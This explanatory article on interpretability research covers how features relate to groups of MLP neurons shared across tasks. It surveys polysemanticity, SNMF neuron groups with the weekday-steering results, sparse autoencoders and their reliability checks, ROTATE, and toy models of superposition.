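# How interpretable features relate to groups of neurons shared across tasks

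## Neurons, features and tasks

A neural network is a program built from many small units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. On any given input, each neuron has a single number as its value, called its *activation*. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what those numbers represent and how they produce the network's output. Many neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection, and the same neuron can matter for more than one skill. Researchers therefore can't interpret a network one neuron at a time, as they could have if each neuron stood for one thing, which was the simplest hope.

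Researchers therefore also describe networks in terms of *features*. A feature is a pattern over a group of neurons that represents one property of the input or one effect on the output. The groups overlap, so one neuron can belong to many of them. Researchers can list both the neurons that a skill depends on and the network's features, but it is not obvious how to get from one list to the other.

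### What an MLP layer computes

Most recent work on the subject concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the *residual stream*. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani describe the stream as a shared communication channel, where each component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately. The neurons discussed here are the hidden units inside the MLP layers.

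Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the output of an MLP layer as a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

Here h is the residual stream at one token, as the layer receives it. Neuron i has a fixed set of input weights, kᵢ, and the dot product kᵢ · h measures how strongly h points in the direction of those weights. The nonlinear function σ then transforms this number. In the original transformer, σ turned every negative number into zero. The output of σ is aᵢ, the neuron's activation on this token. The vector vᵢ is the neuron's *output vector*, which has as many entries as h. After training, vᵢ is the same for every input, so a neuron can only add more or less of its own output vector to the residual stream. After the layer has run, the stream holds h + MLP(h).

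The equation omits some constant terms (biases). It also omits gating, a step in many current models that multiplies each activation by a second number that also depends on the input. Each neuron still contributes one number times one fixed vector, but with gating the number is often negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector.

There are many of these terms. Pythia-410M, a small open language model, has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in all. The models that Li and Subramani studied, which have two to four billion parameters, contain between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

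A single neuron in an MLP layer is at least a candidate for a meaningful unit, in a way that a single coordinate of the residual stream is not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, gives the standard reason. A layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and meanings in the network need not line up with those axes. But the function σ acts on each neuron separately, so inside an MLP layer the neuron axes differ from every other direction. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate its axes and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation.

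### Features and polysemantic neurons

The modern use of "feature" draws heavily on *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks. It proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and that each corresponds to a direction, meaning a linear combination of neurons in a layer. A direction gives each neuron a weight. To measure how strongly the feature is present on an input, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds the results. A single neuron is the direction in which that neuron's weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

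Researchers also use the word more loosely. Barez and colleagues define a feature as any geometric structure in a model's activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. This includes curved surfaces and other shapes as well as straight directions. They regard the claim that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has a fair number of known counterexamples. They also caution that, although researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, other structures in the same model may represent refusal too. The narrow sense is more practical for a question about neurons, because a direction in an MLP layer has a weight for every neuron, so we can tell exactly which neurons it involves and how much.

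The best-known reason to look beyond single neurons is a unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. InceptionV1 is not a transformer, but its units also take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a nonlinear function. Olah and colleagues reported that the unit labelled 4e:55 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They studied it with feature visualization, a method that adjusts an image step by step until it excites a chosen unit as much as possible. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, so they concluded that the unit was not responding to something subtle that these share, such as a rounded shape with two bright spots. They called such neurons *polysemantic*.

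Barez and colleagues set a stricter test for the term. The neuron's activation must be large for two distinct concepts, and changing it must alter the model's behaviour for both. A neuron that activates for car fronts would not qualify if that activation had no downstream effect.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to trace how a network works. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one at a time. The usual explanation for these neurons is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The usual remedy is to look for directions in activation space instead of individual neurons, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums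 of a few features.

### Older versions of the idea

The idea that one unit should help represent many concepts is decades older than transformers, and it began as a recommendation. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, in which each concept has its own unit, with distributed ones, in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. In their main example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections of the units active for "chimpanzee". Because the pattern for "gorilla" uses some of the same units, the network's predictions about gorillas also change. This effect is useful generalization when the items are similar and interference when they are unrelated. Hinton and colleagues also described overlapping groups of units in roughly the sense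 used here, suggesting that one subset might be common to all apes and a different but overlapping subset common to all pets.

In these examples the theorist picked the patterns by hand. Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, criticized earlier demonstrations of generalization for this and showed that a network could learn suitable patterns itself. Two years later Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, made the idea an explicit hypothesis about intuitive thought, proposing that concepts are complex patterns of activity over many units and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. He acknowledged that he was stating a position more than testing it.

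In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues thought a system would still need separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with sharing inside each module. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Researchers can now measure whether language models are organized this way.

According to Medical Xpress (2024), neuroscientists met the same puzzle in 2000, when about 30% of the neurons in the prefrontal cortex seemed to take part as animals sorted images into categories. Sceptics found it absurd that a brain would devote so many cells to one task. Earl Miller, whose laboratory had run the study, and John Duncan replied that a cell used in one task could also be used in many others. This property became known as *mixed selectivity*. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak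 and colleagues, 2013, *Nature*) describes prefrontal neurons as tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task. However, a cell can mix several aspects of one task without taking part in any other, and Miller and Duncan's argument requires cells that take part in more than one task.

### Tasks and the neurons they use

In this literature, a *task* is a set of inputs with correct answers that tests one skill. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) built 46 tasks from minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible but have different correct answers. For two-digit addition, a pair might be 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For subject-verb agreement, it might be "the key", which takes "is", and "the keys", which takes "are". Han and colleagues kept only the pairs where the model answered both inputs correctly,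 because a model that cannot do a task has no mechanism for it worth looking for.

The pairs then supply a way to score neurons. A neuron counts as important for the task if its activation differs between the two inputs and the model's answer is sensitive to that difference. Attribution patching estimates this for every neuron at once by multiplying the difference in activation by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in the activation would move the answer. The top-scoring neurons form a *neuron group* for the task. (A neuron group can also belong to a feature, in which case its members are the neurons with substantial weights in that feature's direction.)

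Researchers choose how many neurons to keep. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% in their main analysis and repeated it with cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026), which studies Pythia-410M during training, uses the top 983 neurons, or 1% of the total. A fixed cut-off produces lists of the same length for a task that relies on fifty neurons and a task that relies on fifty thousand. Li and Subramani instead took the highest-scoring neurons for each of 1,000 examples and kept those that recurred in a large enough share of the examples, at least half in their main results. They call the result a neuron-level *circuit*, where a circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour.

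A high score is only an estimate, so researchers check it by *ablation*. They overwrite the activations of the chosen neurons while the model runs and measure how far its accuracy falls. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on the other member of the minimal pair. Setting a neuron to zero removes everything it was contributing, whereas swapping in its value from 86 + 16 removes only what distinguished the two sums. Han and colleagues used the swap and got similar results with the other two replacements; Li and Subramani used zeros and reached the same conclusions with averages. Li and Subramani also ablated random sets of the same size for comparison, because ablating enough neurons of any kind will hurt a model.

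With a neuron group for each of two tasks, one can ask how much the groups have in common. The usual measure is the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard overlap is 1 when the groups are identical and 0 when they share nothing. Some overlap figures in the literature use a different measure. *Pre-carved Niches*, for example, divides the number of shared neurons by 983, the size of one group, which gives larger numbers. Two groups of equal size that share half their members score 50% on that measure but 33% on Jaccard. If each group were a random 1% of the network, the expected Jaccard overlap would be about 0.5%, and with groups of 0.1% it would be about 0.05%. Even an overlap of a few per cent can therefore be many times what chance would give.

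### Three relations that are easy to run together

"These neurons are shared" can mean several things. Two features may share neurons, as when their directions both give a large weight to the same neuron. Two tasks may share features; for example, addition and subtraction could both depend on a feature for the size of a number. Two tasks may also share neurons, and researchers measure which neurons a task uses by applying attribution and ablation neuron by neuron.

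Two tasks can use the same neurons without sharing any features, so listing the neurons in each feature a task uses can hide how the tasks differ. In an invented example, a layer has only two neurons. One feature is present when both activations are above their averages, so its weights are (1, 1). Another is present when the first is above average and the second below, with weights (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so a network can change either feature without changing the other. One task depends only on the first feature, and another task only on the second. Both tasks use both neurons, so their Jaccard overlap is 1, and ablating the two neurons ruins performance on both. The tasks differ only in their features' weights, which a list of neurons leaves out.

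Attribution patching on these minimal pairs can also miss neurons that two tasks share. Suppose addition and subtraction both rely on a neuron that is active on every arithmetic problem. Its activation is the same on 86 + 15 as on 86 + 16, so the difference is zero and so is its score. The method will therefore leave the neuron off both lists, even though the tasks share it and whatever feature it belongs to.

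So a measured overlap between two tasks can have more than one explanation. The tasks may use the same feature, in which case changing that feature should affect both skills. Or they may use different features that happen to involve the same neurons, and then a method more precise than ablating whole neurons might change one skill without affecting the other. The question is how much of the overlap comes about in each way, and so how well the neurons that make up each feature, together with the features each task uses, explain which neurons the tasks share.

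## How a feature is made from a group of neurons

Comparing a feature's neurons with a task's neurons requires knowing which neurons the feature involves and how much weight each one has. Shafran and colleagues get this information by applying semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) to a record of a layer's activations, without deciding in advance which features to look for.

### From activations to neuron groups

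They start by running text through a language model and recording the activation of every neuron in one MLP layer at every token. For most of their tests the text was only 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, which they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write. The record is a table, A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. SNMF then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

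A ≈ ZY

Z has one row per neuron and one column per feature, so each column of Z is a weighted neuron group. Y has one row per feature and one column per token, and its entries are the amounts of each group at each token. For a single token j, the equation becomes

aⱼ ≈ Y₁ⱼz₁ + Y₂ⱼz₂ + … + Yₖⱼzₖ

where aⱼ is the list of all the layer's activations at that token, z₁ to zₖ are the neuron groups, and k is the number of features, which the researcher chooses.

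The weights in Z can be positive or negative, because neurons in current models often have negative activations. The method is called "semi" nonnegative because only the amounts in Y have to be zero or more. SNMF can therefore include a group at a token or leave it out, but it can't describe the token as a lot of one group minus a lot of another, which would be hard to interpret. It can only add groups together, so they have to behave like parts of a whole. Earlier researchers found that factorizing images under a similar restriction picks out parts such as eyes and noses.

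The algorithm starts with random values and updates the two tables, Z and Y, in turn. With Y held fixed, it finds the best Z with a standard least-squares formula, Z = AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With Z held fixed, it multiplies each entry of Y by a nonnegative factor that reduces the error, so no entry can become negative. At each step, it also keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each column of Z, by absolute value, and sets the others to zero. An MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons, so each group there contains about 143 of them. Shafran and colleagues found that keeping 5% or 10% of the weights in Llama made the features slightly worse at steering the model's output in every layer they tried. They kept 5% for GPT-2, which has smaller layers.

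Each group also has a direct effect on the residual stream:

fᵢ = W_V zᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼvⱼ

The columns of the matrix W_V are the neurons' output vectors, so fᵢ is the weighted sum of the output vectors of the neurons in the group. This sum can represent something that no neuron in the group represents alone. In an invented example, one neuron's output vector promotes the names of days and musical terms, while another's promotes the names of days and suppresses musical terms. If both weights are 1, the musical parts cancel and the sum promotes only the names of days, whereas weights of 1 and −1 cancel the day parts and leave a sum that promotes only musical terms.

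### Whether the groups track concepts

Shafran and colleagues applied SNMF to several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100, 200, 300 or 400 features per layer. Since Y records how much of each group is present at each token, they could look up the text where any group was strongest. One group in Llama was strongest on forms of the word "resonate", another on words for establishing or implementing something, and another on phrases about historical records.

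They tested whether the groups would respond to the same concepts in new text. GPT-4o-mini described each group from the tokens where it was strongest, and then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree) between the group and the activations at any token. They averaged these values within each set and took the logarithm of the ratio:

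S = log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

Over 75% of the groups scored above zero. This is a low bar, since a positive score means only that the group matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. Scores also varied a lot between layers, averaging 2.99 in Llama's first layer and 0.48 in its last. SNMF did about as well on this test as publicly available sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and better than small SAEs with the same number of features trained on the same 200 sentences.

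A group could respond to a concept without influencing what the model writes, so they also tried steering. They amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that", using seven strengths and both signs, and collected eight continuations for each combination. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 2 how strongly each continuation expressed the concept, and separately how fluent it was. The main score for each feature was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the feature's best setting. This mean is low if either rating is low.

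SNMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations on sentences without a concept from the average on sentences with it. This is a demanding comparison because difference-in-means starts from labelled examples of the concept, in this case 72 sentences of each kind. However, the scores were modest, with SNMF averaging between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2 in Llama, depending on the layer. In later layers, the description of a feature came from the tokens that its direction most directly promotes or suppresses, so it is less surprising that amplifying the feature produced text matching the description. I take these results as evidence that many groups have some influence related to their labels, but not that they are reliable controls.

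### The days of the week

In the most informative experiment, Shafran and colleagues applied SNMF to a new set of 200 sentences about units of time and found a group of neurons for each day of the week. They counted how many of the top neurons each pair of groups had in common. All seven groups shared a core of neurons. The groups for Monday to Friday also shared further neurons with one another, as did those for Saturday and Sunday. The day groups overlapped little with randomly chosen groups.

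To see what these neurons do, they amplified some of them in GPT-2 Large, again after the words "I think that". In one run they amplified the core, the neurons that belong to all seven groups. In each of seven other runs they amplified one day's *exclusive* neurons, which belong only to that day's group. They measured the change in the logit of each day's name. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7. Each column of the table below is one run, and each row shows the logit changes for one day's name.

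| Day's name | Shared core | Mon only | Tue only | Wed only | Thu only | Fri only | Sat only | Sun only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | 5.8 | **2.0** | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| "Tuesday" | 5.7 | −0.8 | **0.5** | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| "Wednesday" | 5.4 | −1.0 | −2.2 | **2.5** | 0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| "Thursday" | 5.8 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | **4.5** | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
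| "Friday" | 6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | **1.3** | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| "Saturday" | 5.4 | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | **2.4** | −0.8 |
| "Sunday" | 4.7 | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 | **2.6** |

Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven day names by similar amounts, from 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying a day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the logits of the other days in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions involved neighbouring days. Thursday's neurons raised "Wednesday" by 0.6, and Saturday's raised "Sunday" by 0.7.

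The exclusive neurons seem to suppress the wrong days as well as promote the correct one. Tuesday's exclusive neurons barely raise the logit for "Tuesday", but they lower the logits for all the other days by at least 2.2. The choice between days depends on the gaps between their logits, and in all seven of these runs the correct day's logit rises by at least 1.7 relative to each of the others. So the feature for a particular day appears to have one part that promotes days in general and another that picks out that day.

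This means that features can overlap because they share part of their meaning. The Monday and Friday features share neurons that promote the names of days. Still, the intervention used one prompt and one model, and the table covers only seven words, so it doesn't show whether the core also promotes, for example, the names of months. Days of the week are also closely related, so the result can't explain why a neuron would respond to things as unrelated as cat faces and car fronts.

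Shafran and colleagues also looked for broader groups by applying SNMF to its own output. They factorized Z into two tables with fewer features, Z ≈ Z₁Y₁, to express each specific neuron group as a sum of broader ones. They repeated this with 400, 200, 100 and then 50 features, then adjusted all the levels together to fit the original activations. In GPT-2 Small, groups for individual days merged into broader groups, such as one for the weekend, and then into a group for days of the week.

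They used 873 sentences about the parts and members of everyday things, such as the tyres of a car, to check whether such hierarchies occur more widely. After merging 500 groups into 200, they amplified each broad "parent" group and its more specific "children" separately and compared the tokens that each promoted most. In Llama, an average of 46% of the children's top tokens were also among the parent's top 50, compared with 5% when they paired parents with random groups. The figures for Gemma were 37% and 0%. The children of one parent had almost no top tokens in common with each other. The groups therefore do form hierarchies, but loose ones, since more than half of the children's top tokens are missing from the parent's list.

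### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs are the more common way to find features, and researchers used them on language models before anyone tried SNMF on MLP neurons. In an early example, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected that the layer represented more features than it had neurons, so they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features and analyzed one with 4,096 in detail.

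An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* calculates how much of each feature is present:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

Here x is the list of the layer's activations at one token, Wₑ is a table of learned weights, and b_d and bₑ are learned constants. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the amount of a feature can't be negative. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activations from these amounts:

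x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, with length 1. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the total amount of all the features, which pushes most of them to zero at any given token, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without a constraint like this, countless sets of 4,096 amounts could reproduce the same 512 activations. Several newer designs drop the penalty. For example, a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest amounts at each token and sets the rest to zero.

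Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the activations of MLP neurons, so each direction dᵢ has one entry per neuron. This makes dᵢ a weighted neuron group, like a column of Z. The main difference is that SNMF, as Shafran and colleagues use it, limits the number of neurons in each group. An SAE limits how many features are active at each token, but nothing in its loss limits how many neurons a feature involves.

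Many other SAEs learn from the residual stream or from the output of an MLP layer. Their directions have one entry for each coordinate of the residual stream, which doesn't correspond to a neuron. Researchers can look for neurons whose output vectors point in a similar direction, but no single group of neurons is the correct one. In Llama-3.1-8B, 14,336 neurons per layer write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of neurons add up to the same direction. Attention heads also write to the stream. Such an SAE may show that two tasks use the same feature, but it doesn't directly show which neurons they share.

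SAEs also show *feature splitting*, in which one feature in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific features in a larger one. For example, a small SAE might have a single feature for days of the week, while a larger one has a feature for each day. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting reflects how the model itself builds features, rather than being a side effect of the SAE size the researcher chooses. On their account, a small SAE captures what the days share, while a large one can separate Monday from Tuesday because each has its own exclusive neurons. Recursive SNMF works in the opposite direction, from specific features to more general ones.

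The weekday interventions support this, because both the core and the exclusive neurons affect the model's output. But the evidence comes from SNMF groups, not from tracking an SAE feature as it split. It also does not establish how many features there are, because the researcher's choice of k determines whether the days appear together or separately. Splitting does not always produce a clean hierarchy either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes cases where a general feature, such as "starts with the letter L", fails to activate on "lion" because a separate feature for that word activates instead.

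### How much depends on the method

A method for finding features should give different results on a trained model and on one that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and they scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones.

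The SAEs were finding real patterns in both the trained and random models, since scores dropped to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input with fresh random numbers. But the patterns may have come from the text rather than from anything the model had learned. In the trained models, though, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. This difference would be expected if only training produces abstract features, but the usual scores don't detect it.

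*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts, they scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72. SAEs with fixed random directions did noticeably worse on the editing test.

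Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of these features while accounting for 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The problem may extend well beyond SAEs, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that several kinds of interpretability method, including some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

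The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only these weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of the features were shared. For a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, 42% were shared. Pairs of SAEs trained with a penalty like the one in Bricken and colleagues' loss had a larger share of features in common than pairs of TopK SAEs. Many of the features that weren't shared were still easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily appear again when an SAE is retrained.

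More recent work makes this look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared were active less often, and removing them did much less harm than removing stable ones. Together, these unstable features covered much the same subspace (set of directions) in each run, but each SAE divided it up differently.

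If the same is true of SAEs trained on neuron activations, the number of neurons that two features share could depend partly on the random seed. Comparing features that recur across runs, or whole subspaces, would be safer than relying on individual features from one run.

SNMF has had less scrutiny. Shafran and colleagues got similar scores from three ways of choosing the starting values, but similar scores don't guarantee similar groups. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) lists SNMF among the techniques that give different results on repeated runs. It also tests SNMF on DINOv2, an image model, though not on the hidden neurons of an MLP layer. Three AI judges ranked SNMF's features as the most coherent of 12 sets, but the features accounted for only 57% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE. SNMF may therefore find coherent groups while leaving out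 much of what a layer does.

Another limit is that Shafran and colleagues ran their detection and steering tests with at most 400 features per layer, far fewer than the number of neurons. They also relied on GPT-4o-mini as a judge, though its ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.8) on a sample of 50 examples. Barez and colleagues conclude that the technique competes with SAEs in small tests but that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited. Researchers have nevertheless begun to build on it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), for instance, uses SNMF to find the MLP features specific to a concept and then edits the weights to erase them.

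These doubts matter less for the weekday experiment, which measured changes in the model's output and needed no judge. Arbitrary groups of neurons would be unlikely to produce the pattern in the table. It is much less certain that equally clean groups can be found for most of what a model represents, and some researchers now question whether learned features are needed at all.

### Splitting one neuron into several directions

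Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a single neuron and looking for the separate meanings in its weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) does this with a method called ROTATE, which works without any text and without running the model.

Multiplying a neuron's output vector w by the model's unembedding matrix U, which converts the residual stream into logits, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores show which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. Avrahamy and colleagues noticed that neurons with a single clear meaning tend to have extreme scores for a few tokens and small scores for the rest. The statistic *kurtosis* measures this pattern. Among neurons that earlier researchers had linked to one concept, the median kurtosis was higher than that of 90% of random neurons in Llama-2-7B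 and 95% in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE therefore searches for a vector v, a rotated version of w, that has high kurtosis but still points in roughly the same direction as w. It does so by minimizing

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The logarithm rewards high kurtosis, and the remaining terms penalize v for moving away from w. Avrahamy and colleagues call the result a *vocabulary channel*. ROTATE then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores so that it can't find the same channel again. It repeats the search 50 times for each set of weights. It can also split the input weights that determine when a neuron is active.

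The experiments covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. A channel was removed from an output vector by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it. The model turned the vector into text before and after this change. Removing a channel made its own tokens 87–90% less frequent in the text. Removing a different channel of the same neuron made those tokens 14–24% more frequent on average, though the results varied widely. On the input side, removing a channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero on text that matched the channel and left it nearly unchanged on other text.

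The channels don't account for everything a neuron does. Given text that strongly activated a neuron, an AI judge picked the right channel description from five options 49–60% of the time, compared with 36–49% for SAE features and 20% by chance. DUNE, a method from Bağcı and colleagues, avoids this kind of gap by construction. It groups a neuron's strongest activations by which units in the previous layer caused them, then divides the neuron's input weights among several subunits that always add up exactly to the original. Most of the evidence for DUNE comes from image models, however.

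Different texts can activate a neuron through different input channels, but whenever the neuron is active, it adds a multiple of its whole output vector to the residual stream. A neuron that promotes two unrelated sets of words therefore can't promote only one of them by itself. The other neurons in its group have to cancel the unwanted part, or a later layer has to not respond to it.

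## Why one neuron comes to serve several features

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why training produces neurons that promote two seemingly unrelated sets of words. A network may have more features to represent than it has neurons. Its random starting weights may have put two features on the same neuron, with nothing in training to separate them. The features may be clean directions in activation space, or steps in a calculation, that don't line up with single neurons. Or the neuron's meanings may be related in a way that researchers missed.

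More than one of these explanations can be true of the same network, but which is most common affects what we can infer when two tasks share neurons. If features share neurons for lack of room, the tasks may have nothing else in common. If a neuron's meanings are usually related, tasks that share the neuron probably have related content too.

### Superposition

One explanation, called superposition, is that a network lacks the room to give each feature its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that, under some conditions, small networks represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained the networks on artificial data, so they knew what the features were and could check how each network stored them.

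The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter list h, with m numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature in the hidden layer, and b is a list of learned constants. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions of features i and j. If the two directions are perpendicular, this entry is zero. If they aren't, feature j affects the estimate of feature i, which is called *interference*. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on features that Elhage and colleagues marked as more important.

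The first experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions. Without a ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was present in every input, but as the features became rarer, it stored more than five of them, at angles that weren't perpendicular. The less important features were the first to share dimensions. At first they formed *antipodal pairs*, in which two features have exactly opposite directions.

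An antipodal pair of features shows why rarity matters. Suppose two features share one hidden dimension, and each is independently on (value 1) with probability p and otherwise off (value 0). Their weights are +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| x₁, x₂ | Probability | h | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
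| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are on, so the expected squared error is 2p². The network could instead use the dimension for the first feature alone and output a constant for the second. The best constant is the second feature's mean, p, which the network can produce using b. The expected squared error is then the second feature's variance, p(1 − p).

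When p is 0.05, sharing gives a loss of 0.005 and dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.0475, over nine times as much. Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/3, because 2p² is then less than p(1 − p). The advantage grows quickly as features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. In this example, dropping a feature that rare would give about 500,000 times as much loss as sharing.

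Sharing a neuron reduces the total error only because of the ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, which analyzes the same pair of features, notes that the best linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The total error is then p(1 − p), the same as the error from dropping one feature, so a linear network gains nothing by storing both.

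The same trick works with more dimensions. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart, which makes the dot product of any two of them −1/2. If only one feature is on, the other two readouts are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If all three are on equally, their directions add up to zero, so the network's output is the same as when all three are off. Elhage and colleagues found triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra in their trained networks, though they suspected some of this geometry was specific to the toy model.

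In further experiments, features that tended to occur together usually had perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together tended to overlap, often as pairs pointing in opposite directions. Superposition could therefore explain why a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Few photographs contain both, so confusing them would rarely cause an error.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses a different toy model, in which training divides a layer's limited dimensions among features. Many features get either a whole dimension or nothing. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, features share dimensions in this model only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is on 5% of the time has a kurtosis of about 18, while one that is on half the time has a kurtosis of 1. So rare features can share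 dimensions in this model too, although the exact threshold varies between models.

### From shared dimensions to shared neurons

A polysemantic neuron requires more than a shared dimension. The hidden layer in the first toy model has no activation function, so its axes are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, leaves the output unchanged because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. But the rotation changes which features each hidden unit responds to, so it makes little sense to ask whether one of these units is polysemantic.

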